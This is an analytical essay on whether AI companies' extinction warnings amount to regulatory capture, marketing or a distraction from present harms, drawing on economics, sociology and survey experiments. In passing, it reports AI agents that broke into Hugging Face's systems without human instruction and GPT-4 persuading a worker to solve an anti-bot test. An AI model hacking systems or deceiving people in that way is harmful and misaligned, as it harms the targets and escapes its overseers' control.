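The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, whereas many economists had thought that governments impose it for the public's benefit. Companies want things only a government can do for them, above all keeping new competitors out of a market, and they can offer politicians the votes and money they need. A handful of companies with billions at stake will study a bill closely and lobby to change it, while few of the millions of customers who each stand to lose a few dollars will find out what it does. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline to start up since Congress created the board in 1938.

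In AI the barrier would be the cost of compliance. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a plan for legislation that included risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and explained, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells. The figures below are invented and are based on a rule that costs every lab $20 million a year.

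| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Profit before the rule | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Cost of the rule | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 50% |
| Result after the rule | $1.98 billion profit | $16 million loss |

The small lab closes. Suppose nine others like it close too, and their customers now have $400 million a year to spend elsewhere. The large lab wins a quarter of that business. Because it has already built its models, it keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit, for a gain of $30 million. It can truthfully complain that the rule costs it $20 million and still come out $10 million ahead. So a company's willingness to bear a cost doesn't prove that it has nothing to gain.

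Something similar happened after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU users. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook, the two companies many people had hoped the law would restrain, gained share.

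Sacks also complained that Amodei's plan suits companies whose product is "a single model family" and fails for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Here the cost is fixed per model. If an assessment costs $2 million (again an invented figure), a lab that sells one model to a billion people pays once, while a software company that adapts 30 small models for hospitals and banks pays $60 million. This objection would be very strong against a rule that covered every model, but is much weaker against one confined to the frontier, meaning the most capable models.

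### Bootleggers and Baptists

Many of those who warn of catastrophe, including Hinton and Bengio, sell no AI models and would gain nothing from a barrier to competition. Capture theorists explain their role with an argument that the economist Bruce Yandle, a former regulator in Washington, set out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers could use their profits to reward those politicians, without the two groups ever having to meet.

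The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the distinction between Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his venture capital firm, a16z. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved suppliers, protected from startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive, and that they can win even when the Baptists are right.

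Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks are now much larger, but several of them had grown by buying failing rivals in 2008, two years before the Act. The fall in the number of new banks is better evidence for his side. Americans were founding over 100 a year before the financial crisis and fewer than one a year after it. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that at least three-quarters of that fall would have happened without any new regulation, because of low interest rates and a weak economy. Regulation may therefore account for up to a quarter of the fall, which is a serious effect but much smaller than Andreessen would need to make his case.

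Andreessen also applies the word "bootlegger" too broadly. He says that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably one, and links to a Stanford research project as an example. Alan Jacobs, a scholar who annotated the essay, followed the link and found researchers describing many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Yandle's bootleggers profit because a rule shuts down their competitors. University researchers may have other reasons to exaggerate, but they won't profit in this way, because a rule on AI audits won't close rival laboratories.

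The theory explains how an honest warning can end in a bad law. It can't tell anyone whether the warning is true, and Andreessen accepts that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits. (The report takes up later when a motive should count against a claim, as well as the left's version of the capture charge, in which Karpf noted that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.)

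### Exemptions and open models

Amodei answered Sacks at length in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. On regulation, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level. California's SB 53, for example, places its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million.

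Under a threshold like that, the small lab in the table pays nothing and stays open. The large lab pays $20 million and can't take over the business of competitors forced to close, because none are. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the capture argument.

The threshold does less for a mid-sized company. A lab with revenue of $490 million and a profit of $49 million would owe the full $20 million once it grew past $500 million in revenue. At the same profit margin, it would then need revenue of $690 million to make $49 million again. The threshold therefore protects tiny companies that were never going to threaten the leaders, but burdens a mid-sized one that might. Legislators can soften this by phasing in the duties, or by having the government do the testing and charge each company a share of its revenue. At 0.1%, the large lab would pay $20 million and the small one $40,000.

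VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Exempting these models leaves that danger unaddressed, but covering them brings back the fixed cost.

Defenders of open models think the second choice is much worse. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so other people can run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer can't monitor or recall those copies. A rule requiring developers to keep continuous control of their models would add expense for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it would nearly ban open-weight releases. Sacks said that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side believes it is "too powerful to centralize".

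Amodei replied that open models solve only part of the problem, because running them still takes a lot of computing power, which few companies own. He wants rules that allow open models but address their particular risks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with him about open source all year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The main question is whether it is worse for many people to have access to dangerous abilities or for a few to hold enormous power. Someone who worries more about concentrated power would have a reason to oppose licensing even if compliance were free.

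Large companies also lobby against rules, which is odd if rules benefit them. According to Bores, lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened New York's law. A capture theorist can plausibly answer that companies support the rules they helped to write and fight the others. But if support and opposition both count as evidence of capture, nothing a company does could count as evidence against it. The better test is who pays under the rule, who is exempt, and whether smaller competitors are likely to close. New York's law seems to have let large companies off too lightly, which is the opposite of the failure Sacks fears, and the remedy would be a stricter law.

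Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. The effect on competition depends on which companies must wait. If only the leader must, followers can catch up, which a would-be monopolist wouldn't want. If every company that reaches the leader's level must wait, the leader keeps its lead, and a young company with six months of cash may not survive.

The risk of regulatory capture is at least as good a reason to design a rule carefully as to reject it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but also that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Kahn compares AI labs to restaurants. Big chains probably find health rules easier to follow than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules.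 The comparison somewhat understates the harm a badly designed rule could do, though. A city can lose 50 restaurants with little effect, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so losing even one of them to such a rule would matter.

### "Panic" and "doomer"

Some people who make this case don't think the alarm is a scheme. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he called AI "the new climate change", an "imminent catastrophe" that people use to justify government intervention on very little evidence. He also said he was open to evidence of a real problem, and described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

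Andreessen says that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, and he cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms that now look silly. Jacobs asks in his notes whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a technology's bad effects, and if so, where the archive includes them. Working out how often alarms are false requires counting the true ones too. For example, the physician Alice Hamilton correctly warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison the public.

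Andreessen makes a better argument in the essay when he asks what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. In 2023, people who feared catastrophe had few good answers, but they have had better ones since the Hugging Face attack. Andreessen also argued that AI can't decide to kill anyone because it isn't alive and has no more goals than a toaster. But the models that broke into Hugging Face did so without being alive, and whether they wanted to hardly matters for safety.

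"Panic" and "doomer" are also frames. "Doomer" describes a temperament, and it covers both someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and someone who is certain of it. In the a16z essay, Andreessen extends it to people who merely expect automation to destroy jobs. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, the conservative media critic Bonilla (2026) accused the "Elitist Media" of a campaign for regulatory capture driven by "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse". Bonilla praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves, but the headline had already steered readers by labeling CBS's coverage "Nuance" and its rivals' coverage "Doomerism".

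### The complaint about being heard

People who make this case also complain that talk of survival keeps other arguments from getting a fair hearing. Under the low-bar argument, even a small probability of losing 8 billion lives outweighs almost anything else. Someone who objects that a rule will cost too much, close startups or give officials power over speech can then seem petty or reckless, even if the objection is correct.

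Andreessen worries most about speech. He says officials and activists used social media rules against the worst content to keep demanding more censorship, and he expects the same with AI, where he thinks the stakes are far higher. Frazier (2026), a legal scholar writing for libertarian and conservative readers, fears in *The AI Future* that the haste to "do something" will override people's freedom to work, practise their faith and receive information. He blames utopians as much as doomers, because people who expect paradise wait for it and people who expect extinction feel powerless. Neither group, he argues, attends to the dull decisions about school writing lessons, professional licences and courtroom evidence that will largely settle how AI affects them. He wants trial programmes, and rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

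Expiry dates are a sensible protection against a law passed in fright, and people who fear extinction can support them too. The complaint also fairly applies to anyone who treats the size of the danger as an answer to every objection. But an opponent can still argue that a rule would do little to reduce the risk, and that objection gets stronger as the stakes rise.

Critics of regulation also appeal to fear. Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk", and Sacks warned that an approval agency, which he called a "DMV for AI", would leave models waiting in long queues while China adopted no such constraints. These warnings make people who ask for safety tests sound as if they are helping Beijing. People who warn about AI's risks also face pressure. Baker wanted Amodei to present a more positive image of AI, and Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*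 that politicians had come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability" and wished they would shut up.

### What they would do instead

Sacks's first alternative is for the companies to slow down by themselves. Constantin reported that Sacks told them the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Conservative writers liked this. Bolt (2026) wrote in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that it showed the companies had never needed Washington's permission.

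An AI company doesn't need an antitrust exemption to slow down on its own. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. An agreement between competitors is harder, because antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. Lawyers at an AI company would have reason to worry about that case, whatever Sacks says. Congress could permit agreements on safety while keeping price-fixing illegal, which would answer much of the "cartel" objection.

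On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Lind, who does not favor sweeping regulation, had already said he doubted such arrangements because, with a couple of exceptions, the successes their defenders cite come from industries where little can go wrong for the public.

Lind and Andreessen both prefer existing law, and Andreessen said he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that wasn't already illegal. That argument is reasonable for criminals who use AI, but weaker for the July incidents, because prosecutors usually have to show that somebody intended the crime. In those incidents the models did the hacking, and no person had told them to attack that company.

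Liability doesn't always require intent to harm. Sacks wants product liability to keep the companies in check, and objects to any approval process that would replace it. Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* presents law professor Gabriel Weil's argument that liability may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that victims can sue under existing laws while Congress hesitates.

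Liability also suits people who worry about regulatory capture, because companies pay for the harm they cause. If the large lab in the table causes $20 million of damage a year and the small one causes $40,000, each pays 0.1% of its revenue, and neither has to wait for a licence. In practice, liability can still favour large companies, because one big lawsuit can bankrupt a small company that was careful, while a large one can afford to fight for years.

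Who benefits from liability rules also depends on the details. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives: immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices, and a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. Immunity encourages openness, but it is close to what Sacks fears, since a large company could gain immunity through an audit that a small one can't afford. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance probably won't work without liability, since companies have little reason to insure against harm they will never have to pay for.

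From 9 December 2026 the EU treats software sold on its own as a product under strict liability, so a victim has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the maker was careless. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on developers in advance, so Europe has made only half of Sacks's choice, although Constantin presents the liability rule as Europe making that choice. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, similarly recommends that Congress combine strict liability for harms such as attacks on critical infrastructure with a duty to test models for dangerous abilities. The duty to test would matter most where the damage might be too great for any company to repay.

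## The case that talk of extinction serves the companies and hides present harms

David Sacks distrusts the AI companies' warnings because he expects them to lead to too much regulation, while other critics, mostly on the left, distrust them because they expect too little regulation or the wrong kind.

Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made this case in August 2023 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay workers. They also described the badly paid and often traumatic work of gig workers who label toxic material so that chatbots can avoid it. They considered the companies' research on extinction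 junk science that steered regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also said outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claims because the company wouldn't describe its training data.

*Nature* had taken a similar line in an editorial that June. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price's low-bar argument was one answer, and he and Connelly also replied more simply that people can worry about two things at once. Individuals can, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time.

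Hanna and Bender's article compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason, which is hard to reconcile with agents breaking into a real company's systems in July 2026. But the harms it lists, such as an innocent person being jailed over a bad facial-recognition match, don't depend on how well chatbots reason.

### Cohen's model of a moral panic

The most developed recent version of the case comes from Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Cohen studied the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, in the 1960s. A typical panic, on their summary of Cohen, goes through these stages:

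1. A fairly minor incident attracts national coverage that exaggerates it. At Clacton, over Easter 1964, some young people fought and broke windows, and newspapers reported a day of terror.
2. Politicians and other public figures, whom sociologists call moral entrepreneurs, condemn the culprits as a threat to society's values.
3. Accredited experts issue warnings, diagnose the problem and propose cures.
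4. Authorities respond with punishment, surveillance or new laws. Parliament passed a Malicious Damage Act that summer.
5. The fear fades, but the new powers often stay, and so does the stigma.

Cohen called the people who get the blame "folk devils", and they usually have little power. Blaming them unites everyone else and saves people from asking what made them anxious. Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of the American war on drugs, in which frightening talk about drugs and certain racial groups helped justify mass imprisonment.

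### The panic turned upside down

Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm about AI follows this pattern with two differences. The chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the AI labs spread the alarm themselves, whereas in Cohen's model it comes from outside the group it condemns. And the folk devil is an imaginary version of the companies' own software that can do anything, rather than a powerless group of people.

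Critics argue that AI companies talk about extinction because they benefit from it. A company that calls its product a danger to civilisation is also claiming that the product is powerful. It can then ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that it can build the product before China does.

People inside the labs spread much of the alarm, but they aren't its only source, and it isn't clear that they're the main one. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the survey Alexander cites were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Hinton and Bengio don't fit the inverted model either.

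The word "panic" causes a bigger problem because it depends on a forecast that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute. Cohen could compare the headlines with the broken windows, but nobody can do that for extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix support the forecast with little more than the observation that superintelligence doesn't exist and may never exist. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) go further in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, quoting Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls the evidence for the doom scenarios thin or "even nonexistent". The July incidents made that position much harder to hold.

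Fitting Cohen's stages also doesn't show whether an alarm is false. Around 1961 doctors linked the drug thalidomide to severe birth defects. The press covered it heavily, politicians were outraged, experts called for stricter testing, and in 1962 Congress passed a drug law whose main requirements still apply. These events fit the sequence quite well, even though the alarm was justified.

But a moral panic also involves a simplified culprit, and this part of the idea can apply even when the danger is real. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of "rogue" agents in the attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI's security failures look like a quirk of the machine. Under the familiar law on negligence and product safety, they argue, the question would be who set up the test. This seems right to me as a matter of ordinary responsibility, because a company that fails to secure an agent is still responsible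 if the agent acts on its own.

 

### One word for many machines

Luccioni and LaCroix trace much of this confusion to the word "AI". People use it for a method, a product, a network of data centres or a machine that nobody has built. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things called AI may have nothing in common. A large language model and a small program that uses far less energy can both look for breast cancer in medical images, and both are called "AI".

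The ambiguity of the term "AI" can be useful to the companies. Jensen Huang told an interviewer that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate work are mostly small and predictive, while the boom in data centres serves large language models. Because both are called AI, companies can use the benefits of the climate programs to justify the electricity used by language models.

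These critics think protesters make the same mistake. Posters at anti-AI protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for water use. When people treat all of these as one thing called AI, with a will of its own, they repeat the companies' description of a single powerful agent. An investor who hears that description from the industry's opponents has another reason to believe it.

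Richard Seymour recalls in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech had already named the general problem "criti-hype", defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with the idea that Meta has a "mind-control ray" for selling things. Accusing Meta of controlling minds also suggests to advertisers that its adverts work.

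This could well happen, but Luccioni and LaCroix infer it from how people talk and don't measure it. Some of the protest they describe has also set the industry back a lot, even when its slogans had a muddled target. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted data-centre construction.

They also claim that policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail if the word names no unified class of technologies. That is too strong, because "vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries, and traffic law simply states which rules apply to which. Their objection works better against bills with undefined terms. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never passed, would have governed "high-impact systems" but left the definition to later regulations.

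### Four claims about the warnings

Critics often call the warnings a marketing stunt that distracts the public and puts the companies in charge. This criticism combines four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Advertising: warnings make the product more attractive | Customers or investors value AI more after hearing them |
| Displacement: warnings push present harms aside | People or legislators pay less attention to those harms |
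| Authority: warnings give insiders more say over the rules | Officials defer to the companies or adopt their plans |
| Insincerity: the speakers don't believe the warnings | Private words or actions contradict the public ones |

Only the charge of insincerity depends on what the speakers believe. An honest warning about extinction can still sell a product, crowd out other news or impress a senator. Serazio (2026) makes this point in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, describing the warnings as part of the sale, "intentional or not".

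Alexander overlooks the difference between the speakers' sincerity and the effect of their warnings when he calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He has good evidence that the speakers mean what they say. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. This makes a corporate plot very unlikely, but it doesn't show what effect the warnings have.

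Some critics allege a plot, or something close to one. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats the companies' warnings as only a way to manufacture public trust. Stoller (2026), who writes about monopolies, says in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" in the weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Stoller concedes that the technology is improving and that "some dangerous events have happened recently". The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that executives arranged Coxon's resignation. Altman also responded to the uproar by calling an immediate OpenAI share sale "ill-advised".

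Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes the best historical argument for displacement in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril points out that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

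The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT's release between 2021 and 2023 gave officials a separate reason to reconsider. The EU still passed the AI Act, with rules on discrimination and other present harms.

### Would anyone buy a product that might kill them?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the obvious response to a company that warns about its own future products: "Then why are you racing to build it?" Serazio answers that the warnings work as advertising, because a company asking for hundreds of billions of dollars has to be selling something extraordinary. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails.

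A frightening warning about AI could make a lab more valuable to investors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they see a 20% chance that the lab will build something worth $5 trillion, and think the lab will otherwise be worth $500 billion. Its expected value is then $1.4 trillion. If the warning convinces them that the chance is 30%, the expected value rises to $1.85 trillion. The warning may also make them fear a government crackdown that would leave the shares worthless, but the lab's expected value still rises if they put the chance of a crackdown below about 24%. The risk of extinction itself hardly affects which shares they choose, because extinction would make all shares worthless.

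Talk of extinction may serve the companies, and there is some evidence that companies have made their models sound more alarming than they were. In 2023 OpenAI published an account of GPT-4 persuading a human worker to solve a test designed to keep bots out. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that the account left out the prompts and interventions from humans, and suggests that such stories are the best advertising "money can't buy".

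Paid advertising for AI is quite different from talk of extinction. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and of helping entrepreneurs, while others offered help with book clubs and eulogies. If extinction sold subscriptions, at least a few of the commercials would probably mention it. Gavin Baker's wish for a more positive Amodei is also hard to explain if gloom reliably pleases investors. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign that the AI companies invented a radically new strategy, but it could equally mean that frightening people is usually bad for business.

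Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle whether talk of extinction serves AI companies. Alberto Toscano recounts in *The Superintelligence Racket*, published by In These Times, that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus and still opened on the stock market at about $2 trillion on 19 November. Investors were evidently willing to accept the warning, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. Companies also have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus and can be sued if they don't.

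Toscano borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's definition of a racketeer, someone who "produces a danger and, at a price, the shield against it". This is a harsher charge than false advertising, and it holds only if the danger is real, but Seymour calls the extinction story a fantasy. People who distrust the companies can't rely on both charges, because fraud and racketeering require different laws.

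### Why sincerity doesn't confer authority

David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, responded to the insiders Coxon and Hubinger on 10 September in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026). He wrote that they "do believe what they are saying", but that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He sees marketing hype as a by-product of their warnings. He also thinks that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer thinking, and that its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions.

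Karpf's concession makes his case much harder to answer. The 2013 debate would seriously weaken a claim that Amodei is lying, but Karpf can accept all the evidence that Amodei is honest and still ask why the head of a company should design the system that oversees it. A surgeon can sincerely believe in an operation without being the right person to investigate the hospital's death rate. Knowing how a model works is a reason to be heard on what it might do, but it doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much risk other people should run.

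Karpf questioned Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside each lab. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that the government requires banks to have supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argued that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. He compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

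This is a strong objection to a voluntary scheme, but a government could address it by paying the evaluators properly, giving them the power to publish, and barring them from joining the company they evaluate for a few years. Amodei's November plan adopted part of this approach by asking for legislation.

Karpf is less convincing on what the insiders want. He wrote that they don't believe governments should step in, but The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, which is hostile to Coxon, reports that Coxon wants domestic and international regulation. At the UN, Bengio argued for letting the public decide, which is close to Karpf's own view. People can fear extinction and also think the companies should have less power.

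In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) rejects the insiders' expertise as well as their authority, objecting that AI researchers "are not sociologists, anthropologists, or historians". Their lack of that background matters for predicting how governments and companies will behave, but it matters less for predicting whether a model will get around its controls, a subject the researchers know better than most historians do.

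### The same suspicion, with a different remedy

Critics of regulation make many of the same arguments. Stoller and Sacks both think the companies are using fear to write their own rules. Luccioni and LaCroix warn, as Sacks does, that licences and expensive compliance could shut out small developers and open-source competitors. They complain, as Lind does, that people treat AI as one technology. They also want courts to apply existing law on negligence and consumer protection to AI companies, a position close to Sacks's support for product liability.

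The two camps disagree about what to do. Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, but Karpf calls voluntary slowdowns "unenforceable virtue-signaling". Sacks fears rules that burden a leading company's rivals, while Karpf fears that the leading companies will face only the rules they choose. Luccioni and LaCroix want new laws aimed at particular uses of AI, stronger antitrust and worker protection, and disclosure of AI's environmental impact.

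Karpf doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate AI either. He would have backed strong federal rules under a President Harris, but for now he wants to slow the industry by fighting data centres until a later government can rebuild its capacity to regulate. That plan is reasonable if the main dangers are the ones Hanna and Bender list, but it could be far too slow if Hinton is right that Congress may have only a year to act. Karpf's remedy therefore depends partly on his low estimate of the risk.

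Others on the left don't share that estimate. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Luccioni and LaCroix's own model for a good law, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, also supports his case. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer while the science was still developing, and set up expert panels to recommend changes as it improved. Scientists had already measured the hole over Antarctica by then, but much of the harm the treaty aimed to prevent had not yet happened.

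## Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists the distraction argument as one of the three most popular objections to talk of extinction outside academic debate. The argument appeared again in September 2026, when Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and war machines. The next day, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why anyone would panic when they could just use existing laws.

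The distraction hypothesis can be about individuals or institutions. The individual version is that people who hear about extinction become less worried about biased decisions, job loss or deepfakes. The institutional version is that newspapers, funders and legislatures give extinction some of the space, money and time they would have given to present harms. Either could be true without the other. For example, a senator may be as concerned about biased hiring software as before but still spend an afternoon in a hearing on superintelligence.

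### The experiments

The best evidence on the individual form comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Each experiment had four groups. One read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the answers.

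In Study 1, on 1 February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They then realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, on 21 May, they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each outcome was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). In Study 3, on 13 June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

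The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings. In brackets is the adjusted p-value, the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Without the correction, about three of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
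|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability for existential harm, 1–10 scale | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability for present harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability for present harms, 1–10 scale | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 scale | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms, 1–10 scale | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

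The headlines led people to think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not lead them to think it less capable of causing present harms. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, although only the one from Study 1 remains statistically significant after the correction.

The seventh result, however, fits the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. A biased hiring program may seem less serious when compared with the end of humanity. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but it is practically the same evidence as 0.049, so missing the threshold is no reason to ignore the result.

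A better reason for doubt is that Study 3 did not reproduce the fall of 0.42 found in Study 2. Its estimate was +0.11, and the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which includes a small fall but excludes one of 0.42. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all the statements.

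On the impact question, people rated existential catastrophe about the same as present harms. Anyone who took "if it were to occur" literally should have rated extinction far above biased decisions, so many respondents were probably giving a general impression of seriousness. Both the drop in Study 2 and the lack of one in Study 3 are therefore weaker evidence about whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms.

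The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe in the text as no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Still, a large effect should have shown up, and none did. In Study 3, people in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

### What five headlines can't show

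The experiments measured what people said just after a single exposure. Weeks of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get bored. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, but they weren't random samples of either country's population.

The experiment's timing also matters, because a headline about losing control of AI described a conjecture in early 2024 but since July 2026 can describe a break-in at Hugging Face. A more believable threat might draw more concern away from other harms, or it might make every warning about AI more believable, including those about present harms. There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment since then.

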